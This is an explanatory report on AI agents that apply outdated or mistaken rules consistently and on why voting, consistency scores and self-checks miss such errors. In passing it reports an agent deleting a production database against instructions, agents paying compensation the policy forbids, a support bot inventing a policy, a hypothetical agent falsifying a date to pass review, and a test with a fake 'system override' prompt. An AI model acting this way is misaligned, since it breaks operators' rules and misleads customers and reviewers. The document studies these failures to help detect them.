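# Mistaken rules that AI agents apply consistently, and how to find them

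## What it means for an agent to apply a mistaken rule

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, with little or no human step in between. Organisations give their agents rules to follow, and those rules change. An agent applies a mistaken rule when the rule it follows differs from the policy in force on the date of the decision, or rests on a factual error. The resulting errors recur whenever the same kind of case comes up, unlike the erratic errors many people expect of language models. They are hard to spot because the agent carries out the wrong rule as competently as the right one.

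Customer refunds are a realistic setting for the problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, sells a customer-service product called Amazon Connect. The AWS announcement *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes an agent that can look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. PYMNTS reported a further expansion of the product line in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

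### Where an agent's premises sit

A premise is a statement of policy or fact that the agent relies on to choose an action, whether or not its output mentions it. A premise can be in any of four places. The first is the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, which hold information from the training text, such as how long shops usually allow for returns. The second is the instructions that the deploying organisation writes for the agent. The third is the documents that the agent retrieves while handling a case, such as help-centre articles. The fourth is stored memory, the notes that earlier sessions left for later ones.

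*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the stored memory of coding agents, which holds such things as repository policies and facts about the computing environment. The paper counts a record as a premise when it guides which tool the agent uses, what the agent acts on, or the details of the action. An agent may retrieve many records that guide none of these, so the paper tests a record's influence by changing it and checking whether the proposed action changes too.

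A wrong premise can produce the same behaviour whichever of the four places it is in. An agent may issue identical refunds whether it got a 30-day refund window from its weights or from an old help page, so the operator cannot tell from the refunds alone which of the two to correct.

We can say that such an agent "believes" the window is 30 days if "belief" means only the information that drives the agent's action. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a belief as what guides a model's response, which need not be what the model holds to be true. Other writers are stricter about using the word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria for counting something inside a model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *Still "Talking About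 Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) urged caution with words like "belief" because these systems work so differently from people, though he thought less caution is needed as systems gain the ability to retrieve web pages or run code. We can ask which refund window an agent is using without settling that dispute. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats agents' "cognitive errors" as an analytic category that implies no human-like mental state.

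Some evidence suggests that the narrow sense is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. The experiment supports the general idea that one hidden quantity can account for many decisions. But all the questions concerned uncertain yes-or-no facts, and none concerned a company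 policy, so it is unclear how well the idea carries over to an agent processing refunds.

### A refund agent with the wrong window

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. The shop has cut its refund window from 30 days after delivery to 14, but the agent still applies the 30-day limit. The shop receives 10,000 requests a month.

| Days since delivery | Requests per month | Policy in force (14 days) | Agent's rule (30 days) | Agent's decision |
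|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | 7,000 (70%) | Refund | Refund | Right |
| 15 to 30 | 1,200 (12%) | Refuse | Refund | Wrong |
| More than 30 | 1,800 (18%) | Refuse | Refuse | Right |

The old rule gives the right decision in 88% of cases. In the other 12%, the agent pays a refund it should have refused, so all of its errors favour the customer and every refusal is correct. Of the 8,200 refunds the agent pays, 1,200, or about 15%, are mistaken, and the customers who receive them have little reason to complain.

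The 88% depends on when customers write in. If more of them waited until the third week, the same agent with the same rule would be wrong more often, and if nobody wrote in from day 15 to day 30, it would make no errors. An exact definition therefore has to compare rules rather than error rates. Let P(x) be the decision that the policy in force requires in case x, given the true facts, and let R(x) be the decision that the agent's rule produces, given the facts as the agent has them. The rule is mistaken if R(x) differs from P(x) for at least one case x that the policy covers. For the refund agent, any request from day 15 to day 30 is such a case.

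An agent can have the policy word for word and still apply a mistaken rule because it has a fact wrong. Suppose the shop excludes final-sale goods from refunds, and the agent works from a product list that wrongly marks one model of headphones as final sale. It will refuse every refund on those headphones, and checking its copy of the policy won't reveal why. A single mistyped delivery date affects only one decision, and becomes part of a mistaken rule only if the agent carries the same false fact from case to case.

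Peng and colleagues similarly distinguish a bad premise from a bad outcome. They call a stored record defective if its value differs from the authoritative, currently valid one, or if the record does not apply to the task. They count a failure only when the defective record also changes the action and the outcome is incorrect or unsafe. In their example, a coding agent's memory lists a protected branch of a software project as unprotected. The agent proposes a force push, a command that overwrites the branch's history, which the project's policy prohibits. By the same reasoning, the refund agent's 30-day premise is defective for all 10,000 requests and causes a failure in 1,200 of them. The premise may also be authentic, in that it accurately copies an earlier version of the policy.

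### Slips, breaches, deceit and bad policies

Wrong refunds can have other causes, and most of the distinctions between them come from research on human error. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes slips and lapses, mistakes, and violations. In a slip or lapse, an action does not go as planned. In a mistake, a person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. HSE also observes that people in unfamiliar situations often use rules they remember from similar situations, and that these rules may not be correct. The refund agent's error is similar.

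A slip is an error that varies from run to run because the agent applies a correct rule unreliably. In the refund example, the agent has the 14-day rule but miscounts the days across the end of a month and pays a request made on day 20. Given the same request again, it usually refuses. *Aegis* (2025) describes a similar problem in agents handling airline bookings. They could apply the airline's rules on changing a reservation when they saw the rules in isolation, but had more trouble following them when other information surrounded them.

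Slips are harder to distinguish from mistaken rules than the definitions suggest. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis* (Tallentire, Smith and colleagues, 2015) applied to junior doctors a classification by the psychologist James Reason, which puts applying a "bad" rule and misapplying a "good" one under the same heading. Misapplications can also follow a pattern. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a poker agent wrote out a correct rule: raise if the hand's estimated share of the pot exceeds the price of staying in by more than 0.05. In one hand the two numbers were 0.42 and 0.167, so the rule called for a raise, but the agent declined, saying its hand had only "marginal strength". Of 218 such misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution.

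Errors this lopsided don't look like slips. The agent may have been following a second, more cautious rule that it never wrote down. If so, the rule it applied was mistaken, although the rule it stated was fine. The count can't confirm this, because it shows the direction of the errors but not whether the agent would make the same error if it played the same hand again. A refund agent could similarly write "14 days" in its notes and then pay late requests whenever the customer sounds upset.

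In a knowing breach, by contrast, the agent has the 14-day rule, takes it into account, and pays the day-20 request anyway, perhaps because its instructions also press it to keep customers satisfied. Knowing breaches are hard to establish from outside. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a case in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. That looks like a knowing breach, but the agent could also have deleted the database because it had lost track of the instruction or thought the instruction didn't cover that command. HSE similarly warns that when people make mistakes because of poor training, investigators often treat those mistakes as violations.

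Deceit adds a false statement that conflicts with the agent's own premises. For example, an agent that has the 14-day rule deceives if it pays the day-20 request and enters the delivery date as 12 days ago to get the payment through review. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception is inherently relative to beliefs. An agent on the old rule says something false when it tells a customer "you have 30 days", but it isn't deceiving anyone and would pass an honesty test, because the statement matches the information it uses to make decisions.

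Finally, the agent may apply a bad policy correctly. Suppose the shop counts the 14-day refund window from the date of the order, so some parcels arrive after the window has closed. The agent refuses those refunds, as the policy requires. Customers have a fair grievance against whoever wrote the policy, but the agent's rule is not mistaken. A rule is mistaken only if it differs from the policy in force, even if that policy is unfair or foolish.

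### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability from validity, and Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, applies the distinction to coding agents. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result reflects what the measurement is supposed to capture. Kitchen scales that always read 50 grams heavy are reliable and not valid. For an agent's decisions, reliability means the same result each time and validity means the right result. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, for a family of properties that also includes robustness and predictability. What they call consistency is the narrower idea.)

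Take a single request made on day 20, which the agent should refuse, and suppose the shop runs it ten times.

| | Right on most runs | Wrong on most runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Refuses ten times: the 14-day rule, applied reliably | Refunds ten times: the 30-day rule |
| **Unstable** | Refuses eight times, refunds twice: occasional slips | Refunds seven times, refuses three times: frequent slips, or no settled rule |

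Some agent failures do fall in the stable-and-wrong cell. Mehta had GPT-5 try to fix 50 software bugs, five times each. For 19 of them, the agent submitted a fix on every run and every fix failed the project's tests. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), a separate study of question answering, used a similar two-by-two table and found between 5.5% and 10% of tasks in the consistent-but-wrong cell, depending on the model. Neither study involved a changed policy, and the failures could come from misreading a bug report or a question. The figures therefore show that agents repeat wrong answers, but they are little evidence of how often a deployed agent has an outdated rule.

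A measure of consistency can give such an agent a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds, and then average over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on every run, 0.36 if p = 0.8, 0 if p = 0.5, and 1 again if it fails on every run. They did this deliberately to measure consistency separately from accuracy, which is sensible as long as nobody reads the score as a sign of correctness. The refund agent has p = 1 on 8,800 requests and p = 0 on the other 1,200, so its average score is 1.

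The same agent therefore falls in both stable cells, depending on which request someone picks, and repeating a request cannot show which cell that request belongs in. A place in the stable-and-wrong cell doesn't prove that the agent is applying a mistaken rule either, because an agent that knowingly broke the 14-day rule every time would also land there. A more basic problem is that reviewers can sort decisions into the right and wrong columns only if they know the policy in force. A reviewer who still had the 30-day document would mark all 10,000 decisions as right. What evidence could show that a rule is wrong when the agent's decisions are steady, competent and mostly correct?

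## Where agents get mistaken rules

An operator who discovers that an agent applies a 30-day refund window still has to find out where the 30 days came from. The table lists five possible origins, which tend to leave different evidence.

| Origin | Example | Evidence it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception learned in training | The agent applies 30 days because many shops do | No document contains the rule, and the same model makes the same error for other shops |
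| Missing clause | The policy gives no window for gift cards, so the agent borrows the one for clothing | The policy is silent on the case, and the agent's rule resembles nearby text |
| Ambiguous clause | The policy allows "14 days", and the agent counts from the order instead of the delivery | The agent has the current text and can quote it in its own support |
| Outdated document | The agent retrieves last year's help page | An earlier version contains the agent's rule word for word |
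| Old note in memory | A note from an earlier session gives the window as 30 days | The documents are current, and the error stops when the operator clears the note |

A mistaken rule can have more than one of these origins. An agent may fill a missing clause with something it learned in training, and a note in memory may be a copy of an old help page. If an operator deletes the note but leaves the page in place, the same note may reappear a week later.

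### Misconceptions learned in training

Language models learn how shops, airlines and landlords usually operate, and an agent may apply that general knowledge where an organisation's own rule differs. It is hard to prove that a deployed agent's mistaken rule came from this knowledge, because an investigator has to rule out every document and note that could have supplied the same rule. Benchmark designers usually try to neutralise the knowledge instead. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional airline its own thresholds, deadlines and labels so that an agent cannot pass by knowing how airlines usually behave.

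Training may also give a model a disposition that overrides a rule it has. In one test, an airline had cancelled a customer's flight five days ahead, and the customer politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps and pay compensation. The airline compensates only for cancellations it announces less than 72 hours ahead. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts. The agent's files contained the rule in 31 of those attempts, and it still paid in 23 of the 31. But when a customer's message contained a fake "system override" ordering a $500 credit, agents paid in none of 144 attempts.

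Devanathan and colleagues attribute the payments to the underlying model's bias towards being helpful. They did not test that explanation against others, such as the agents failing to work out how much notice the airline had given. One agent that correctly refused had first calculated the notice as 119 hours. Under either explanation, an operator who compared the agent's documents with the policy would find nothing wrong. In all three of the benchmark's settings, most failed checks occurred even though the agent already had the policy it needed, so a wrong decision is weak evidence that the agent's documents are wrong. Some of those agents never asked the customer for a crucial detail.

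### Missing clauses

The same benchmark includes a controlled test of what agents do when a policy doesn't cover a case. The test uses a fixed set of 67 support tickets for a fictional company that sells access to AI models. Seven AI coding agents, called builders, each read the company's documents and wrote a support agent. Each support agent then handled the tickets using only what its builder had put into it, without access to the original documents. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran every support agent and played every customer. A program checked whether each ticket ended in the right state, for example with the right team assigned.

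The researchers prepared five versions of the documents, and each builder started afresh on every version.

| Version | What the documents are like | Effect on tickets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | They state every needed rule clearly | Baseline |
| Fragmented | They split rules across related pages | Much less harm than deleting clauses |
| Incomplete | They lack decisive clauses from two rules | Median loss of 15 percentage points |
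| Conflicting | They include dated drafts and archived pages that contradict current rules | Little or no loss |
| Noisy | They mix the relevant pages with unrelated ones | Little or no loss |

One of the deleted clauses said which team handles requests to export audit logs, which are records of activity in a customer's account. Under the complete policy, these requests go to one of three teams, depending on how the customer runs the service. The incomplete version lists the routing as an open item, "pending platform ownership update". An agent given this version should leave the team field alone or pass the ticket to a person.

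Most of the support agents instead sent the tickets to a team called Eng Platform. Devanathan and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of this. In their main text, agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket, and the team's name came from a note marked as no longer applicable. In the appendix, which counts ten tickets for each builder, the agent built by Gemini 4 Carbon passed six, the one built by GPT-6.1 Sol passed two, and those from the other five builders passed none. There, the name came from a list of whom to page during an incident. In both accounts, the agents took the name from text that did not govern audit-log exports.

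According to the appendix, the error was so regular because all seven builders had written a guess about audit-log routing into their support agents as an ordinary instruction, without marking it as a guess. The agents were following that instruction rather than improvising on each ticket. In 55 of the 61 wrong routings, the agent assigned the team on its first turn. The agents that passed hadn't noticed the gap either. They passed because they put off assigning a team until they had finished collecting details.

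This one clause could account for most of the 15-point loss. Ten tickets are 15% of 67, so an agent that passed all ten with the complete documents and failed them all without the clause would lose 15 points. The median is therefore a poor estimate of the harm a typical missing clause does. That harm depends on how many tickets the clause affects, just as the refund agent's error rate depends on how many customers write in between day 15 and day 30.

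Contradictions did less damage than gaps because, when two pages conflict, the right rule is still in the documents and the agent only has to choose between them. In this test the choice was easy. The contradictory pages carried dates or labels such as "draft", and each version had at most 60 documents, so a builder could read them all and discard the old ones. When a clause is missing, the agent has no second statement to compare. It has to notice that the clause is missing and then hold back from choosing a team, even though one on the ticketing system's list looks plausible.

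Unmarked contradictions could be much worse. If a shop has two undated help pages, one giving 14 days and the other 30, an agent has no obvious way to choose between them. Devanathan and colleagues acknowledge that real company documents often contain such contradictions and that their test did not. They ran each builder only once on each version, so small differences between versions mean little.

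### Ambiguous clauses

An agent can also have the complete, current text and read it differently from how the organisation meant it. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PolicyBank* using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In some tasks, the benchmark's answer key disagreed with the written policy. Other researchers had treated these disagreements as mistakes in the key and corrected it. Choi and colleagues instead treated the key as the policy the organisation intended and the document as a flawed statement of it. They examined tasks that four leading models consistently failed and found three classes of gap between the written policy and the intended one.

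| Class of gap | What the written policy provides | What the organisation intends |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations "given health or weather reasons" | Insurance covers other reasons too, such as a work conflict |
| Under-specified exception | A customer can exchange an item for a different option of the same product | A customer whose item arrived broken can also have an identical replacement |
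| Logical contradiction | An eligible passenger who complains of a delay and wants to change or cancel can have $50 | An eligible passenger can have the $50 without wanting to change or cancel |

An agent can read the insurance clause too narrowly or too broadly. If it takes "health or weather" as a complete list, it refuses to cancel an insured booking for a passenger with a work conflict. In the experiment, a developer's feedback indicated that a refusal of this type was wrong, and the agent adopted a broader reading. It then passed several similar tasks but also allowed a voluntary cancellation that the answer key ruled out. After a second correction, it settled on a rule that separates unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

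The right reading is not entirely clear. The researchers' clarification extends the insurance to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances" in one place and to any reason the passenger gives in another, and one of their test tasks expects the agent to accept a "change of plans". Whether the original refusal was mistaken also depends on which source is authoritative. If the airline stands by its written clause, the agent was right to refuse and the answer key was wrong. Real organisations have the same difficulty when managers disagree with the written policy. Somebody has to decide which one counts before anyone can call the agent's rule mistaken.

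PolicyBank, the method the paper proposes, changes how the agent interprets the policy document without changing the document itself. The agent keeps a set of notes, each covering one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each note lists when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. After each task, a second model reviews the conversation and a developer's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or makes no change.

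The researchers tested the method on 30 new tasks that they derived from ten of the original ones. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Pro passed 1% without any memory, 74% with PolicyBank, and 90% with the researchers' own clarifications of the policy. PolicyBank therefore closed 82% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. The improvement was smaller on a stricter test, which required the agent to succeed on all four attempts at a task. The agent scored zero without memory, 48% with PolicyBank, and 87% with the clarifications, so PolicyBank closed about 55% of the gap.

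Much of the improvement came from the feedback. When developers told the agent only whether it had passed or failed, its score on single attempts was 31%, and it almost never succeeded on all four attempts. The better results required someone who knew the right outcome to explain it. The new tasks also came immediately after the original task that exposed the same gap. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can extend a correction to similar cases, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could discover its own misreading without help.

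### Outdated documents and old notes

Agents can often still find old policies after an organisation replaces them. Devanathan and colleagues tested this at a larger scale with their fictional airline, which had more than 10,000 documents and changed its policies over six stages. They compared agents that searched the original documents with agents that used a rewritten version, such as a set of linked notes that a builder updated at each stage. For agents that searched the originals, the pass rate was 11 to 13 percentage points lower on tickets where a rule had changed than on tickets where it was new. For agents that used a rewritten version, it was 3 to 7 points lower. The researchers think this is because the original documents keep old rules beside current ones, whereas a builder that rewrites its notes replaces the old rule.

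The airline had raised its compensation for long delays from $150 to $175 for requests it handled from 15 August. On one ticket, an agent searched for the August update but paid $200, a figure from a misleading page titled "Disruption Compensation - Phase 2". Agents avoided the old amount more reliably. In 288 later attempts on two tickets that involved it, none paid $150.

Holding many outdated versions of rules may do a lot of harm, though a few seem to do little. When agents had every rule they needed, they resolved about 70% of tickets if they held few outdated versions and about a third if they held six or more. This is only a correlation, and rules that change often may also be more complicated. The researchers also note that finding an old rule in an agent's files does not prove that it caused a particular error.

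Rewriting also creates a copy that can go out of date. In one update, the builder Claude Sonnet 5.5 used modification dates to choose which documents to read and missed the newly added files. Its support agent's pass rate fell sharply. An operator who checked the company's documents would find them up to date, because the outdated text exists only inside the agent.

Memory has the same problem, and the notes accumulate without anyone deciding to publish them. The coding agent that Peng and colleagues describe had recorded a protected branch as unprotected, and correcting the project's policy would not change that record. A note can also be wrong from the start. The agent's memory contained an overly broad reading of the insurance clause, which led to the improper cancellation on a later task.

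An agent that saves its past successes as examples could also entrench a misreading, because it may count a run as a success when it has followed a flawed clause exactly. Choi and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. On the shop's new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% without memory, but 27% and 30% with two memory methods that learn from successful runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same methods raised the score slightly, from 31% to 36% and 39%. There were only nine such tasks, so neither result is strong.

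### Public cases

Three well-known cases involve wrong rules in deployed systems. All three systems answered questions or emails, and none is known to have acted on its rule in any other way. The public evidence that the error recurred is stronger in some cases than in others.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026) reprints the news outlet's 2024 investigation of the bot. Ten staff members separately asked the bot whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, which are government rent subsidies, and it said no each time. But the city forbids landlords to reject tenants because of where their income comes from, except in some small buildings where the owner or the owner's relatives live. The bot also wrongly said that restaurants could refuse cash and that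 employers could take workers' tips.

We therefore know that the bot repeated the voucher error, though not every time. It had once given a reporter at The Markup the right answer, and it also answered correctly when Quartz asked about tenants on rental assistance. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages, so a quirk of English wording is unlikely to be the cause.

The origin of the error is less certain. US federal law does not require most private landlords to accept vouchers or shops to accept cash, and New York is stricter on both, so the bot may have applied general knowledge from its training instead of the local rules. But it was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages, and a missing page or a failed search could also have caused the error.

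Later problems with the bot look more like slips. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the bot said it had no information about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when auditors asked again. The agency responsible put the bot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors objected that the agency had used the wrong count of questions, and calculated an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Neither estimate shows whether the errors were scattered or concentrated on a few rules.

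By then the city had added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the bot would accept. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and his spokesperson confirmed plans to remove it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February.

Only one exchange is known from the Air Canada case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot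 and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal had a screenshot of what the chatbot told Moffatt, but no evidence about what it told other customers. An Air Canada representative had admitted that the bot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the company had noted the issue so it could update the bot. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error was in the bot's stored content, in which case other customers would have received it too. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the bot may not have used a language model. The error probably didn't come from a missing clause, since the airline had published the correct rule.

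The third case concerns Cursor, an AI coding assistant from Anysphere. In April 2025, users complained that Cursor was logging them out unexpectedly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records that a support bot called "Sam" allegedly justified the logouts with an invented policy, and that some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. eWeek quotes an email, from a now-deleted Reddit post, in which the bot described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy."

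It is unclear how often the bot gave this explanation. Fortune describes customers who contacted support and were told that the logouts were expected under a new policy, while eWeek mentions only one user who received the email. Both accounts trace the story to a user's post. As with the audit-log routing, the bot's documents may not have answered the question, and the bot supplied a plausible answer. But the audit-log guess was a written instruction that the support agents used on ticket after ticket, whereas the bot may have invented its policy for one email and given the next customer a different explanation.

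## Why consistency and confidence do not show that a rule is right

Suppose Anysphere had sent the same complaint about logouts to Cursor's support bot ten times. Ten identical explanations would have suggested that the bot was following a settled rule rather than making up a new policy each time, but the rule would still have been wrong. Repeating a run tests whether an agent's answer is stable, but many methods for detecting errors treat a stable answer as probably correct. Operators can also ask the agent how confident it is, or have a second model check its work. These methods can catch slips, but a mistaken rule can pass all of them.

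### The argument for repeating a run

The argument that consistent answers are likely to be right rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model's wrong answers vary from run to run, because there are many ways to be wrong. The second is that its right answers recur, because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same one. If both are true, an answer that comes up on most runs is probably right, and widely varying answers are a sign that the model may be wrong.

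The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) makes the argument precise. As Kohli explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), if each voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Votes are independent if one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. In a repeat-run check, the runs are the voters.

Mehta's study of question answering supports the argument. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required facts from more than one passage, and the models could search for passages, read them and submit an answer. Mehta called a model's behaviour on a question consistent if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on the consistent questions and 41% to 65% on the inconsistent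 ones.

Part of this gap comes from difficulty, since easy questions tend to produce both consistent behaviour and right answers. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta attributes the exception to Claude having too little variation left to measure. So agreement between runs is some evidence of a right answer on a mixed set of questions, but it would be no evidence in the refund agent's case, because that agent never varies.

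### Errors that repeat

Majority voting hardly helped in Mehta's study, although it would have removed many wrong answers if they had varied freely. Discarding the questions on which three runs disagreed worked better for three of the four models.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
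| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Even with ten runs, voting raised Llama's score by only 4.4 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.4. Mehta contrasts these results with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier work on models that reasoned to an answer in a single turn. Mehta proposes that an agent which searches for the wrong thing early on builds every later step on that search. Filtering for answers on which all three runs agreed also left errors, with about one answer in eight still wrong for the best three models and more than one in four for Gemini.

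Claude was the most accurate model, but its errors were among the hardest to catch by looking for disagreement. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. These consistent errors occurred on 10% of all questions for Claude and 5.5% for Llama, so a reviewer using only this method would miss more of Claude's errors, even though Claude made fewer overall. These shares are somewhat too high because the scoring program penalised harmless differences in wording. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the apparent consistent errors were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

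An operator can make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. One way is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Mehta lowered it from 0.7 to zero in a small test with 20 questions. Claude went from an average of 1.7 different action sequences per question to exactly one, and its accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini went from 2.2 to one, and its accuracy stayed at 75%.

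Repeated errors can be very similar in detail. In the coding study, Mehta compared an agent's failed fixes for the same bug. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.80 to 0.91, depending on the model, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for fixes to unrelated bugs. This comparison probably overstates how uniform the errors were, because fixes for the same bug edit the same code and would resemble each other anyway. Still, the results are consistent with an agent misreading the bug report the same way each time.

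*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated errors using trivia and science questions. The researchers recorded the answer a model gave with randomness turned off, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing. In one such error, a model said that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. In another, a model said that the Moon is new, instead of full, when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun. The researchers found the claim about aluminium on blogs and suggest that some of these errors come from misconceptions in the training text, though they could not inspect that text to check.

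The study counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so these made up a growing share of the remaining errors. This gives reason to doubt that a bigger model will leave only errors that repeated sampling can catch. However, these were open models from 2024 that answered from memory, and the trend may not extend to current agents that look things up.

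Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

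The drop is almost inevitable, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, leaving no disagreement for the detector to measure. Scores below 0.5 are also unsurprising, because some correct answers vary between samples and the detector rates them as more suspicious than errors the model repeats in every sample. It is more informative that other detectors also did worse. When the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true, scores fell from 0.67–0.85 on varying errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones.

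### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an agent that decides whether to grant refunds errs on 10% of requests, and a system runs it three times on each request and uses the majority decision. The majority is wrong when at least two runs err. If every request has the same 10% chance of error and the runs err independently, the probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that a mistaken rule makes the agent wrong on 5% of requests every time, and that its total error rate is still 10%. The remaining 95% of requests then have an error rate of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. Voting cuts that to about 0.8% but does not correct the errors the rule causes. The total error rate is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

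| Number of runs | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 5% of requests are always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The two agents look the same after one run. Voting over more runs lowers the second agent's error rate to 5% and no further. The refund agent with the 30-day window makes no slips, so voting would leave its error rate at 12% however many times the shop ran it.

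*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voting system that assumes independent errors. The system splits a job into small steps, has several agents attempt each step, groups the results by meaning and chooses from the largest group. With models that err on 5% of steps, the paper puts the error rate at 0.11% for five agents. By adding agents, up to 13, whenever a vote was close, it reports reaching 3.4 errors per million, the manufacturing standard for defects that the system is named after.

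The case for treating the runs as independent is that they use different random seeds and temperatures. It also depends on the assumption that agents that err will not systematically settle on the same wrong answer. But a new random seed changes only the model's random choices, not its training or the policy document in its instructions, so every run still starts from the same premises.

Repeated runs of a model can share an error even when their random variation is nearly independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi estimation, which means making rough guesses at unknown quantities. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its guesses scattered around their own average, and one guess's distance from that average was almost unrelated to another's. But the averages were wrong, and different models' averages were wrong in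 similar ways. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83 across pairs of models, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Averaging more guesses removes the scatter but not the shared error.

Patel and colleagues account for correlated errors by giving an upper limit on the system's error rate of (1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p. Here P is the error rate under independent voting, p is one agent's error rate, and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the agents err on the same steps. They measured a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. If p is 5%, the second term is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, which allows 4,000 errors per million.

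The formula gives only an upper limit, so the true rate could be lower than 4,000, but the formula cannot guarantee a rate of 3.4. The researchers also write that an 11-agent version would tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their formula then gives an error rate of 4.95%, barely better than a single agent's. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct systematic errors, and that it failed in their tests when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that no agent had. A policy change that no agent has heard about is an example of such missing knowledge.

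*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, measures the same loss in votes, counting N attempts with correlation ρ as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. The study also gave the attempts different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, to make their errors differ more, but this did not help.

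### Agents that settle early or repeat a failure

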